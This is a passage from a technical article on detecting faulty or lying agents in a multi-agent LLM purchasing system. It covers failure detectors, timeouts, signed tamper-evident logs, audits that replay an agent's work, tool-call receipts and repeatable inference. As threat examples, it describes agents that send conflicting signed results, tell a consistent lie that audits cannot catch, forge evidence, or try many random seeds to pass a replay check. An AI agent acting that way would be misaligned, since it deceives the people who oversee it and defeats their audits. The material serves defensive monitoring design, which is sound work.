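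2. **An open state can stay open.** For any message still in transit, there is an order of events that delivers it and leaves the state open. Otherwise the decision would at some point depend on one agent's next step. The others must be able to decide without that agent, since it may have crashed, but they cannot tell whether it has taken the step.
3. **This can go on forever.** Repeating the second step for each waiting message in turn produces a run in which every message arrives, no agent crashes, and nobody decides.

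The result does not mean that agreement usually fails. Freiling and colleagues describe a 1983 algorithm by Michael Ben-Or in which agents reach a decision with probability one by repeatedly flipping coins. Fischer and colleagues contrast their result with the synchronous case, for which solutions were already known.

### Suspicion instead of proof

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), took a different approach. They asked how good a crash detector has to be for agents to reach agreement, leaving aside how to build it. In their scheme, each agent has a detector that gives it a list of peers it currently suspects of having crashed. Two properties describe the quality of the list:

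- **Completeness:** every crashed agent eventually appears on every correct agent's list and stays there.
- **Accuracy:** no agent appears on a list before it has crashed.

A detector can easily be complete by suspecting every agent, or accurate by suspecting none. A perfect detector is both, and engineers can build one with timeouts if they know firm limits on message delay and on how slow a working agent can be.

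The "eventual" versions relax accuracy. An eventually perfect detector may make any number of mistakes for some finite time, then makes none. An eventually strong detector is weaker, because it guarantees only that from some point on, no agent suspects at least one particular correct agent. It may keep wrongly suspecting all the others from time to time. Chandra and Toueg proved that agents can reach consensus even with some detectors that make infinitely many mistakes, though with the eventual kinds a majority of the agents must be correct.

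An eventually perfect detector suits networks whose delays stay within some limit most of the time. A might start with a timeout of 30 seconds and suspect F when it expires. If F's reply arrives after 40 seconds, A stops suspecting F and raises the timeout to 60 seconds. If a limit exists, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the false suspicions stop.

A cannot tell when that has happened, because its record at any moment also fits a run in which the limit is higher than A's current timeout and F is merely slow. The guarantee covers the run as a whole, so F's presence on the current list gives A reason to suspect that F has crashed, but not enough reason to believe it.

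Freiling and colleagues explain that consensus algorithms can tolerate wrong suspicions, which may delay a decision but never cause two agents to decide differently. The same principle applies to A. If A suspects that F has crashed during a price check, it can ask E as well, and a mistake leads only to a duplicate check. But if A pays a supplier by another route because G is silent, it could pay twice.

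### Peers that answer promptly and falsely

If B answered every question within two seconds but lied, a crash detector would never list it as a suspect, and A might even come to prefer B to slower, honest peers.

Freiling and colleagues explain why a detector for such faults is harder to build. A crash looks the same whatever the agents are working on, but whether a message is wrong depends on what the protocol required the sender to send. The detector therefore has to depend on the protocol.

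Muteness detectors are a partial solution. They suspect a peer that has stopped sending the messages a particular algorithm needs, even if it still sends others. If F answers every status request but never returns the price check, a muteness detector would suspect it, but a crash detector would not.

*The Silence Was the Bug* (2026), a blog post written in the voice of an AI assistant, describes a failure of this kind. A stuck background session blocked the scheduler, and for seven days the assistant sent no briefings or calendar reminders. Its heartbeat checks kept running and it still answered its user's messages, and the user didn't notice the problem until the seventh day. This is one anecdote, but the mechanism is ordinary, since heartbeats and scheduled work often run in separate parts of the software.

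A muteness detector still depends on timing, so it too can only suspect a fault, not prove one. It also does not check whether the messages that arrive are true.

### Timeouts for tasks that take seconds or hours

Freiling and colleagues give a formula for the longest possible wait for a reply when delays and speeds have known limits:

ρ = Δ + s·δ + δ·Δ

A measures the wait, ρ, in its own steps. Δ is the most steps a sender can take before its message arrives, s is the most steps F needs to receive the question and send an answer, and δ is the most steps A can take while F takes one. The three terms cover delivering the question, F's processing and delivering the answer.

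Suppose Δ is 5 and δ is 2. For a price check with s = 20, the longest wait is 5 + 40 + 10 = 55 steps. For a supplier search with s = 5,000, it is 10,015 steps. Each type of task needs its own timeout, because a timeout of 55 would make A suspect almost every agent that is searching for suppliers, while one of 10,015 would leave A waiting far too long for a crashed price checker.

If a language-model agent decides for itself how many pages to read or how often to retry, s has no upper limit unless the designer sets one, for example by capping the number of tool calls.

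Most networks do not guarantee a maximum delay. Freiling and colleagues cite years of internet measurements in which a few round trips took far longer than the rest. A longer timeout makes an agent less likely to mistake a delayed reply for a failure but does not rule it out, so the designer has to choose an acceptable error rate.

Suppose 1% of correct replies take longer than A's timeout, and A makes 500 calls a day. Even if every peer is working properly, A should expect 500 × 0.01 = 5 false suspicions a day. If a peer crashes once every ten days, A will raise about 50 false suspicions for each correct one. An operator who receives these alerts will probably start to ignore them.

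Waiting for several missed signals before suspecting a peer can reduce false suspicions. A heartbeat is a short message that a peer sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Suppose each heartbeat has a 1% chance of being late, and A suspects a peer only after three late heartbeats in a row. If the delays are independent, the chance of a false suspicion at any one check is 0.01³, or one in a million. With 500 checks a day, A should expect one false suspicion in about 2,000 days. But A also takes longer to notice a real crash, about 30 seconds instead of 10 if heartbeats come every 10 seconds.

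Delays are often correlated, because the agents may share a network or a model provider. Suppose one late heartbeat in ten comes at the start of an outage that also delays the next two. The chance of three in a row is then at least 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand, and A should expect a false suspicion every two days, which is 1,000 times the rate if delays were independent. If every late heartbeat started such an outage, A would be back to five false suspicions a day despite requiring three late heartbeats in a row.

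A should suspect a shared outage when more than f peers fall silent at once. If f is 2 and B, C, D, E and F all fall silent together, at least three of them are correct, so the problem may be the network or A's own connection, and A should postpone judgment on individual peers. Otherwise, it might replace five working agents because of one broken link.

### Choosing the signals

Designers can combine four kinds of signal:

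| Signal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout on each call | Needs no cooperation from the peer | One value suits only tasks of similar length |
| Heartbeats | Reveal most crashes quickly, even during long tasks | May continue after the work has stopped |
| Deadline in the task contract | Makes lateness a breach of protocol | Needs a realistic limit on the work |
| Progress receipts | Show which parts of the work the peer reports as finished | Cost extra messages, and a faulty peer can invent them |

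A deadline in the task contract differs from a timeout because the peer has agreed to it. Suppose B accepts a search and agrees to send either a result or a request for more time by 3 p.m. If B sends neither, it has committed an omission fault. If nothing arrives by then, A can't rule out a lost or delayed message, but it can rule out that B is working correctly and has not yet sent anything.

A progress receipt should contain something that changes only when the work advances, such as the names and prices of the suppliers B has checked since the last receipt. A receipt that contains only "still working" is just a heartbeat. Receipts listing suppliers and prices would have exposed the stuck scheduler and let A check a few of the prices itself.

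For a three-hour supplier search, A could ask B to confirm the task within ten seconds, send a heartbeat every minute and a receipt every twenty minutes, and deliver the result by a fixed deadline. For a price check that takes seconds, A needs only a timeout and a second agent to ask if B doesn't reply in time.

Timeouts that adjust themselves need an upper limit. If A raises its timeout whenever a suspected peer turns out to be alive, a hijacked F can answer a little later each time until A waits for hours. With a limit, A will sometimes suspect a peer that is merely slow, which is acceptable if the response to a suspicion uses few resources and can be reversed.

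If G is silent after a payment order, A cannot tell whether the order or the receipt went missing. A should resend the order with the same payment number, and G's protocol should require it to make only one payment per number. Then, as long as G is correct, resending the order won't cause a second payment if G has already paid.

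## Finding faults that leave proof in messages

When F stays silent, A can only suspect that F is faulty, because the reply may still be on its way. But some messages could come only from a faulty agent, and receiving one is enough for A to believe that the sender is faulty, however slow or lossy the channel is.

### Messages that no correct agent would send

In *A Sufficient Condition for Gaining Belief in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Schlögl and Schmid (2023) define a message m from B to A as obviously faulty if B's protocol does not allow B to send m to A under any local history that B could have. If A has recorded such a message, A believes that B is faulty.

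Take the earlier example of an offer without a price, which B's protocol forbids. The proof assumes that A has recorded such an offer but does not believe that B is faulty, and derives a contradiction:

1. By the definition of belief, there is a run that fits A's record in which both A and B are correct.
2. A is correct in that run, so it did not imagine the offer.
3. The channel delivers only messages that the named sender really sent, so B sent the offer.
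4. B is correct in that run, so its protocol allowed the offer under the history B had at the time.
5. B's protocol does not allow such an offer under any history, so the run cannot exist.

The proof doesn't depend on f, so a correct A could still rely on it if a shared weakness had made five of the seven agents faulty, even though the rule of f + 1 confirmations would fail. But the proof does require an accurate description of B's protocol. If B may leave out the price when a supplier quotes only on request, and the engineers forgot to include that exception, A will wrongly conclude that B is faulty.

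This test misses most lies, including B's false "closed" from earlier. Schlögl and Schmid stress that a message is not obviously faulty if it is impossible only in the run that actually took place, so a plausible lie about something only B has seen is not obviously faulty.

### What agents report about themselves

Suppose B's protocol lets it send "I am faulty" only if it believes this, and A receives that message. If B were correct, its belief would be true, so it would be faulty, which is a contradiction. A therefore believes that B is faulty. This holds even if B is bluffing, because sending the message without believing it breaks the protocol.

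Schlögl and Schmid prove this separately because the message is not obviously faulty by their definition. B's protocol does allow it, but only in histories where B's own record shows that B has made an error.

A can't learn whether B is correct from the message "I am fine", because every agent believes that of itself, even a faulty one. When B's model answers a status check with "OK", A learns only that B was running when it replied, as it would from a heartbeat.

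With language models, the designer has to keep fault reports separate from ordinary apologies. A model may apologise for a mistake it did not make if another agent accuses it. If B's protocol allows such apologies, a correct B could send one, so A cannot conclude from it that B is faulty. A usable fault report would come from the software around the model, and only after a specific check has failed, for example because a receipt has no matching tool call.

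### Why the sender's identity matters

The third step of the proof fails if another agent can send messages in B's name. Agent A could then conclude only that B is faulty or that somebody forged the message. If agent F were hijacked, it could also send "I am faulty" in B's name and get B removed even though B is working.

A connection that reliably identifies B is enough to convince A that B sent a message. To convince C as well, A needs the message to carry a digital signature, which anyone can check but only the holder of B's secret key can produce. *The Fault Detection Problem* (Haeberlen and Kuznetsov, 2009) assumes such signatures, which remain valid when one agent forwards another's message.

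They also assume that a correct agent never gives away its key, so an agent that leaks its key counts as faulty even if it does everything else properly. In the purchasing system, the key should stay in the software around B's model, where a malicious web page cannot get the model to reveal it. If all seven agents run in one process that can read every key, a signature from B shows only that something in that process signed the message.

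### Which faults are detectable

Haeberlen and Kuznetsov ask which faults correct agents could detect if they pooled all their evidence. They count only two things as evidence: proof that an agent sent a message and proof that it received one. Given a set of suspects, every fault then falls into one of four classes:

| Class | What the pooled evidence shows | Example | Detectable? |
|---|---|---|---|
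| Non-observable | Everything fits a run without faults | B tells everyone that an open supplier has closed | no |
| Ambiguous | Someone is faulty, but perhaps none of the suspects | A total is impossible, but only one of three possible culprits is a suspect | no, unless the set of suspects grows |
| Omission | A suspect has not sent or acknowledged something it should have | F never returns a price check | yes, but only as a suspicion |
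| Commission | The suspects sent messages that they could not all have sent if they were correct | B signs two different results for one search | yes, with proof |

The proof for the first two classes compares two runs that look the same to the correct agents. For a non-observable fault, only one run contains a fault, so a detector would have to accuse a suspect in that run and nobody in the other, using the same information. For an ambiguous fault, a different agent is at fault in each run.

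Their example of an impossible total can be adapted to purchasing. D and E each send F a delivery charge between €1 and €10, and F adds the two and sends A the sum. A receives €23, which is above the €20 maximum, so at least one of D, E and F is faulty, but A does not know which. The fault is ambiguous if A suspects only F, but it is a commission fault if A suspects all three, and A can then ask F for the signed charges. A signed charge of €18 from D would show that D is faulty, whereas charges that do not add up to €23 would show that F is. If F refuses to produce them, A continues to suspect it.

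In an asynchronous system, an agent can never have self-contained proof of an omission. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov therefore require only that the detector eventually suspects a faulty agent permanently and never suspects a correct one permanently. If time limits are known, an agent can be certain of an omission, as in the lock-step rounds described earlier.

They also calculate what detection costs in the worst case. The figures are the number of messages that correct agents must send for each message in the original system:

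| Faults to detect | Messages per original message | With n = 7 and f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission faults | f + 2 | 4 |
| Omission faults | 3f + 4 | 10 |
| Omission faults, with all correct agents reaching the same verdict | at most (n − 1)² | at most 36 |

Requiring agents to reach the same verdict adds no work when detecting commission faults, because each agent can check the proof for itself. With omission faults, a suspicion may turn out to be groundless after any message, and the agents then have to update one another.

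Haeberlen and Kuznetsov prove that an overhead of (n − 1)² is unavoidable only when about half the agents or more may fail, which for seven agents means f ≥ 4. If most agents are sure to be correct, they suggest leaving detection to a group of 2f + 1 agents, which reduces the overhead to roughly n(2f + 1). For the purchasing system, that is 35 instead of 36. For 100 agents with f = 2, it would be about 500 instead of 9,801.

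### How PeerReview collects the evidence

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a working system that detects both kinds of fault. It requires correct agents to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Agents must also be able to sign messages, and at least one correct agent must regularly check each agent.

The agents that do the checking are called witnesses. With f = 2, two witnesses per agent are enough, because if B is faulty, at most one of its witnesses can be faulty too. Suppose D and E are B's witnesses, and B sends A a search result:

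1. **Both sides commit to the message.** B enters the result in its log and sends it to A with a signed summary of the log so far. A checks the signature, logs the receipt and returns a signed summary of its own log. Neither can later deny the exchange.
2. **The summaries fix the whole log.** Each one contains a hash, a short code computed from the new entry and the previous hash. If B changes an old entry, the later hashes no longer match the ones it has signed.
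3. **The witnesses compare summaries.** A forwards B's signed summary to D and E. They ask B for its log and check that every summary they have received fits a single chain.
4. **The witnesses replay the log.** D and E each run a reference copy of B's software, starting from a saved state. They feed it the inputs in B's log and compare its outputs with the ones B recorded.
5. **The witnesses follow up on silence.** If B ignores a message or refuses to hand over its log, they send it a challenge that a correct agent could answer.
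6. **The other agents fetch the results.** They collect evidence and open challenges from the witnesses and check them for themselves.

In symbols, the hash of entry k is

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k))

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins pieces of data end to end, and s_k, t_k and c_k are the entry's number, type and content. The log is tamper-evident rather than tamper-proof, since B can still rewrite it but cannot make the new version match the old signatures.

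PeerReview distinguishes between suspected and exposed agents. B is suspected while it has an unanswered challenge, and a valid answer clears it. B is exposed once another agent has proof that it broke its protocol, and it stays exposed. A correct agent can be suspected only temporarily, for instance during a network failure, and no correct agent ever exposes it. If all of B's witnesses are faulty, PeerReview may miss B's faults, but it still won't expose a correct agent.

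PeerReview detects only faults whose effects reach a correct agent. If F sends G a forbidden message, and a faulty G hides it and otherwise behaves normally, the other agents have no evidence of a fault. PeerReview also detects faults only after they happen. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that accountability alone is not enough where a fault does irreversible damage, such as a cash machine paying out money. G's payments are similar, so they need a check before they go out.

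The researchers tested PeerReview on a network file server, a peer-to-peer email service and a system in which 100 clients forward streamed video to one another. In the email test, three faulty machines denied holding a stored item, and PeerReview exposed them after their first false answer. In the video test, a client that refused to forward anything soon stopped receiving content.

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
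|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty file-server request | 0.08 ms | 1.6 ms |
| File-server throughput, two witnesses per server | full | about one third |
| Email traffic per machine, five witnesses | 18.0 kbit/s | 80.5 kbit/s |
| Growth of each email machine's log | none | 14.4 MB per hour |

Signatures caused most of the delay, but that delay is small compared with a language-model call that takes seconds. Throughput fell because each server also replayed the work of two others, though it stayed near normal during short bursts when the servers postponed their audits. For language-model agents, replay would take the most computation, and a model that picks its words partly at random does not meet the first requirement without changes.

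Catching every fault also gets harder as the number of agents grows. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that the email service could grow to about 130 machines if PeerReview had to catch every detectable fault and 10% of the machines were faulty. If a one-in-a-million chance of missing a fault was acceptable, the service could grow to more than 10,000 machines.

### Exposing an agent that tells two stories

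Suppose every search has a number, and B's protocol allows it to sign only one result per number. For search 41, B tells A that the supplier has closed and tells C that it is open. A correct B could have sent either message, so neither message by itself shows that B is faulty.

If C forwards its copy to A, A has two signed results for search 41. In every run that fits A's record and in which A is correct, B signed both, which no correct B would do. A therefore believes that B is faulty. This is the same argument as for a single impossible message, applied to a pair. D can also check the pair without trusting A or C, because neither could have forged B's signature.

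Without signatures, A would have only C's claim about what B had said, and like the loyal lieutenant, A could not tell whether B or C was lying. The search number is just as important because without it, a correct B could have sent both messages if the supplier had closed between them.

Some agent also has to compare the messages. Under PeerReview, A and C both forward B's signed summaries to D and E. If B kept a single log containing both results, the replay will not reproduce them both. If B kept separate logs for A and C, the summaries will not fit a single chain. However, if C is faulty and hides its copy, A may never find out that B sent them conflicting results.

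### Votes that identify the culprits

Faulty agents can also break a joint decision by equivocating. Suppose the seven agents vote once on whether to keep or drop a supplier, and each agent decides when it has five matching signed votes. If A decides "drop" and C decides "keep", they hold ten votes between them from seven agents, so at least three agents voted both ways. A and C can identify those agents by comparing votes.

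This cannot happen with at most two faulty agents. If the assumption that f = 2 is wrong and it does happen, the signed votes identify at least three of the agents responsible. *ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) defines accountable consensus by two requirements. The agents must reach agreement if fewer than a third of them are faulty, and if two honest agents decide differently, every honest agent must eventually identify at least n/3 faulty ones.

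The number of votes needed for a decision affects how many faulty agents the group can identify. In *Basilic* (2022), if a decision among n agents needs h votes, a disagreement reveals at least 2h − n faulty agents. With seven agents, that is at least three when h is 5 and at least five when h is 6. But when h is 6, two silent agents can block a decision.

Blockchains use such evidence to impose fines. In Tendermint, a widely used agreement protocol, a split caused by double voting in one round leaves proof that participants with more than a third of the voting power voted twice, according to *SoK* (2026). The system can then confiscate their deposits without accusing anyone who followed the rules. Purchasing agents have no deposits, but the same kind of proof could justify removing them.

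Even when proof of a fault exists, some agents may not have it. *Beyond Optimal Fault Tolerance* (2025) points out that correct participants may still disagree about who is guilty, and it adds a recovery procedure to resolve the disagreement. In *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (2021), every accusation carries a proof that a third party can check, so agents can at least pass accusations on without vouching for them.

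Many company systems use lightweight agreement protocols, such as Raft, that tolerate only crashes, so one corrupt machine can break them. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds enough signed evidence to expose at least one culprit if that happens. The method relies on an auditor that can ask every machine for its records. It needs 58% less communication than PeerReview while machines are copying log entries to one another. In a test with four machines and short messages, it reached 87.8% of Raft's normal peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay.

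Blaming agents for a stalled decision is harder, because the evidence consists of missing messages. In *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025), agents blame one another whenever a round of voting makes no progress. When the network is working properly, a majority never blames a correct agent. So if the network works properly in more than half of the rounds, any agent that a majority blames in more than half of all rounds must be faulty. A refined version of this rule ensures the agents always find at least one culprit.

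Lewis-Pye and colleagues prove that this kind of accountability is possible only if the network is unreliable less than half the time and fewer than half the agents are faulty (at most three out of seven, for example). The result applies to protocols that also tolerate as many faults as possible under ordinary conditions. But conflicting votes can identify culprits even if all but two agents are faulty, without extra assumptions about timing.

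### Disputes over what was sent

Signatures do not settle every dispute. *CLARINET* (Robie and Yoon, 2025) describes a case in which the sender's log contains a message with a valid signature, while the receiver's log contains a different message with an invalid signature. The sender may have sent the second message with a bad signature so that it could later deny sending it, or the receiver may have invented the message. An auditor who has only the two logs cannot tell which happened.

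Robie and Yoon solve this by sending each message through a witness, a third participant that keeps a record. If the original sender's signature on a message is bad, the receiver gives both the sender and the witness a weak penalty, since either could be responsible. It gives a strong penalty only when it is certain who is to blame. Robie and Yoon prove that, for any message, the penalties on malicious participants outweigh those on honest ones.

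In simulations of networks with 100 to 10,000 participants, 10% to 90% of them malicious, malicious participants ended up with worse reputations on average than honest ones, even when they were in the majority. The difference almost disappeared if the malicious participants behaved well for the first 90% of the simulation. The scheme roughly doubles delivery time, adds at most about 2 KB per message for each participant, and offers no remedy if the witness colludes with the liar.

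A reputation score is not proof, and the purchasing system can avoid this dispute with less work. PeerReview requires the receiver to discard any message with an invalid signature. If A acts on such a message, A has broken its own protocol, regardless of who wrote the message.

### A consistent lie

Suppose B now falsely tells every agent that the supplier has closed. B signs one result for search 41 and keeps one log, in which it records an invented closure notice as the text of the supplier's web page. B answers every challenge on time.

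When D and E replay the log, the reference copy of B's software reads the invented notice and also reports a closure. The hashes match, the signatures are valid and no message is missing. D and E would see the same evidence if the supplier had closed and B were correct, so the fault is non-observable. Haeberlen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. Detecting that fault would require data from other stations or a satellite.

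If the supplier signed its notices, B could not have invented one, but ordinary web pages have no signature that B could pass on. The engineers can instead have C also check the page. If C finds that the supplier is open, A has two conflicting reports but no proof against B, because the page may have changed or C may be wrong. B's signed log still prevents B from changing its account of what it saw.

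## Specifying a language-model agent so that violations show

The protocols described so far forbade second results for the same search and offers without a price, so such messages could prove that B was faulty. A language model comes with no such rules. If B's protocol is just "run this model on your record and send what it writes", almost nothing B writes can prove a fault.

### Why a correct agent could have sent almost any text

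A message from B is obviously faulty if B's protocol does not allow it under any local history. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Every token has some chance, so almost every text does too. Many systems discard the least likely tokens first, but this excludes a text only after a particular history. The same text would be likely after a different history, such as one in which A asked B to repeat it word for word. So if B answers a question about printer paper with a poem, the poem is not obviously faulty, because a correct B could have sent it.

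Whether A can detect a fault in B from its messages depends on how many messages the protocol permits, not on whether B is random. A model that always picks the top-scoring token gives only one answer per history, but A can't see B's history, and some other history would have produced the same text. An agent that must flip a coin and send "heads" or "tails" is random, yet the message "edge" would prove it faulty. A designer can restrict what B may send whatever its history. Alternatively, B can commit to its history in a signed log, as in PeerReview, and the designer can restrict what B may send given that log.

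*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes these agents as neither deterministic nor verifiable, and cites a proof by Jo and Park that they need new verification methods that tolerate variation in their output. Most deployed agents fit this description. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that a correct participant can reason differently from its peers, so D and E cannot call B faulty just because their own models would have answered differently. Engineers can still make messages checkable by restricting their form, and make a model's computation repeatable by changing the software that runs it.

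### Messages with a fixed form

B's protocol could require every search result to be a record with these fields:

| Field | Permitted content | Violation that A can see |
|---|---|---|
| Search number | A number that A issued | Two different results for one number |
| Supplier | An entry in the company's list | An unknown supplier |
| Status | "open", "closed" or "unknown" | Any other word |
| Source | Web address, time of the visit and hash of the page | A missing entry |
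| Quotation | An exact passage from that page | A passage that the page does not contain |
| Receipt | A signed record of the visit | A missing or invalid signature |

The software around B's model checks each record and reruns the model if it finds an error, so a bad draft is not yet a fault. But if A receives a record signed by B with the status "probably closed", the software has failed or something has bypassed it. By Schlögl and Schmid's theorem, A then believes that B is faulty.

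A list of permitted words can't show A whether B followed the rule "report a closure only after visiting the supplier's page", because the rule concerns B's history, which A can't see. If the report must contain a receipt for the visit, A can check the rule from the message alone. G can check payments the same way. If A's protocol requires every order for a more expensive supplier to include three signed closure reports, an order with only two shows G that A is faulty.

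A fixed form also loses information. A supplier may have merged with another company, or stopped selling paper but kept selling other goods, and none of the three statuses fits. The designer could add "other" and send those cases to a person. A free-text notes field would be more convenient, but the survey describes a refund tool whose notes field carried an attacker's remark from an outside billing system. A's software should not let anything in such a field trigger an action.

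The form does not stop B from lying, since "closed" is always a permitted status.

### Receipts for tool calls

A receipt for a tool call is useful only if the model can't forge it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software around the model makes the tool calls and signs a receipt for each with a key the model can't read. The receipt records which tool ran, hashes of its input and output, selected facts, and the number of results. The software then compares the model's claims with the receipts.

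Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, 1,200 of them with planted hallucinations. The method caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that never happened, 87.6% of wrong counts and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Checking a reply took less than 15 milliseconds. But these receipts use one secret key for both signing and checking, so anyone who can check a receipt could also forge one. The receipts are enough for checks inside B's own software, but B needs a public-key signature to convince A.

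*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) uses public-key signatures and keeps the signing key in a separate process, where compromised code around the model can't reach it. Each receipt also distinguishes a completed call from one that failed, crashed midway or never started, because only a completed call supports a claim that the work is done.

The signature checks rejected all 200 altered receipts in Maxwell's tests. A second step, which uses a small language model to find claims of completed actions in the agent's prose, was much less reliable. In a live test of 60 replies, the system caught 25 of the 26 that made unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 honest ones. If the agent had to write "payment 812: completed" in a fixed field, ordinary software could look up payment 812 without interpreting any prose.

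An attacker who controls all of B's software can still sign false receipts. In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that receives a call therefore signs the receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. In the purchasing system, the company's bank would sign a receipt for each payment, so a compromised G could not forge one. Figuera acknowledges that an agent can avoid leaving a receipt by not making the call, that a service can collude with the agent's operator, and that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. The first problem is solved if G's protocol forbids it to send "paid" without the bank's receipt, although G can still stay silent.

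### Evidence that the receiver can recheck

A receipt for visiting a page does not show that the page supports B's claim. B might also attach a genuine receipt from one search to a claim from another. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prevent this by hashing together the claim, the exact passage, the page version and the sequence of steps that led to the claim. If B changes any of them, the hash no longer matches.

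The combined hash caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted substitutions. When the attack moved a claim from one record to another, the combined hash caught 99% of cases, compared with 18% for a citation with a separate log and 23% when a shared run number was added. Creating, checking and later rechecking the record took about 2 milliseconds in total.

A quotation can be exact, and its receipt valid, even if the passage doesn't support the claim. For example, B might quote a page that reads "Our Leeds warehouse has closed" as evidence that the whole supplier has closed. Hu and colleagues' simplest test of support compares the words in the claim with those in the passage, and it accepted all 16 examples designed to fool it. A stricter test still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the errors were of a new kind.

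A can at least read the passage about the Leeds warehouse and reject B's conclusion. But A's judgment may be wrong too, so the disagreement is evidence against B rather than proof. Mechanical rules avoid relying on A's judgment. For example, if the protocol requires the price in B's offer to appear as a number in the quotation, A's software can check that exactly.

All of these checks depend on whatever recorded the page or the tool's output. Hu and colleagues assume the recorder is honest, and Maxwell excludes tool servers that report success while misreporting what they did.

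### Why identical prompts give different answers

PeerReview's witnesses can replay B's log only if B is deterministic, and language models usually are not, even without random sampling.

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature zero, the model always picks the top-scoring token, so the same prompt should always give the same output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that commercial services give varying answers even then. In one of its experiments, cited by Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in *DiFR*, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different outputs.

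The variation starts with rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. If a computer kept only three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects language models. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and the software chooses the order of additions to suit the batch's size. With one request, it may split a long sum between two processors and add the halves, while with four it may give each processor whole sums to work through in order.

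The batch size depends on how many other customers are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, calls this changing load the main reason answers vary. The numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores. The model then continues from different text, and the answers diverge.

### What repeatable inference costs

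Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. It also works with random sampling if the request fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. The guide *Batch Invariance* for vLLM, a popular program for running language models, gives an example at temperature 0.7 whose output does not depend on the size or order of the batch.

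The fixed order prevents the software from using the fastest method for each batch. Zhao and colleagues found that this reduced the tokens a server could generate per second by up to 74%. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server handling 11 requests lost 56% of its speed because one of them needed a repeatable answer.

Three newer methods reduce the cost:

- **CoRun** processes each prompt separately, then fills every batch up to the same size with dummy entries while the model writes its answers. This was 15% to 324% faster than batch-invariant software.
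- **LLM-42** generates text at normal speed, rechecks every token with a repeatable calculation and corrects any differences.
- ***MarginGate* (2026)** rechecks a token only when the leading candidates have such similar scores that rounding could change the winner.

On each of three models, CoRun gave the same result for each of 32 prompts whether it ran the prompt alone or with 31 others, though the test covered at most eight output tokens per prompt. It suits busy servers, because its dummy entries waste most of the computation when few requests are active. The purchasing company would probably be better off with LLM-42, which can limit its rechecks to replies that could lead to a payment.

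*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* removes one source of variation, the number of processors that share a model. Zhao and colleagues do not promise the same output on different hardware or with a different software version, so D and E should use the same type of hardware and the same software versions as B. They also need a copy of the model, so they cannot replay a commercial model that B can reach only through its provider.

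### Random choices that others can replay

If B's model samples at random, D and E also need its random choices. B could record its seed in the log, but *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) identifies two problems with this. Anyone who learns the seed can predict B's later choices. If B picks at random which of F's price reports to recheck, for example, F could lie only in the ones B won't recheck. B could avoid this by choosing a new seed after each audit, but then B could choose a seed that gives the result it wants.

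The second problem is serious for language models. Suppose B wants to report a false closure, and its model outputs "closed" in one sample out of 100. B could try about 100 seeds, record one that produces "closed", and pass the replay with an exact match.

CSAR, an extension of PeerReview, prevents this. B and other agents first generate a starting value, x₀, by a joint coin toss that B cannot control. In simplified form, B then computes a chain of values and hashes each one to get a random number:

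x_{i+1} = the cube root of x_i modulo n

r_i = H(x_i)

Here n is the product of two large primes that only B knows, and knowing them lets B compute the cube roots. Other agents are assumed to be unable to do so, but they can easily check that the cube of x_{i+1} is x_i modulo n. Each value B reveals therefore confirms the earlier ones without revealing the next.

With a 1,024-bit n, which is short by current standards, B needs less than 20 microseconds to generate a number and the others need less than 10 to check it. B can still calculate its own future numbers, so the protocol should also specify which numbers belong to which search. Otherwise B could delay a question until a convenient number came up.

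The witnesses must use the random numbers in exactly the same way as B. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a mismatch that can arise with the program Ollama, which uses no random number when only one token is left after it discards the unlikely ones. If B runs Ollama and a witness does use a number at that step, the witness will be one number ahead of B from then on, and an honest B could look faulty.

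CSAR makes the random choices repeatable but does not control rounding, so B needs repeatable inference as well. With both, B's protocol permits exactly one output for each logged history. If B's output differs from it by even one token, D and E have proof that B is faulty, and anyone with the same model and setup can verify that proof.

### Testing outputs statistically

If exact replay takes too much compute or the hardware differs, D can test whether B's text is close enough to what the right model would produce. This can reveal that B's provider has swapped in a cheaper model. Karvonen and colleagues report that the open model Kimi K2, as served by some companies, matched a reference version by only 61–72% on rough measures of tool calling.

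Token-DiFR feeds B's text to a trusted copy of the model and finds the token that the copy would have picked at each position with the same seed. The copy continues from B's text rather than its own, so one early difference does not affect everything after it. Over 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest.

For each position, the method also measures how strongly the copy prefers its own token t̂ to B's token t*:

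δ = (ℓ(t̂) + T·g(t̂)) − (ℓ(t*) + T·g(t*))

Here ℓ is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature and g is random noise determined by the seed. δ is zero if the tokens match and usually small if they differ because of rounding.

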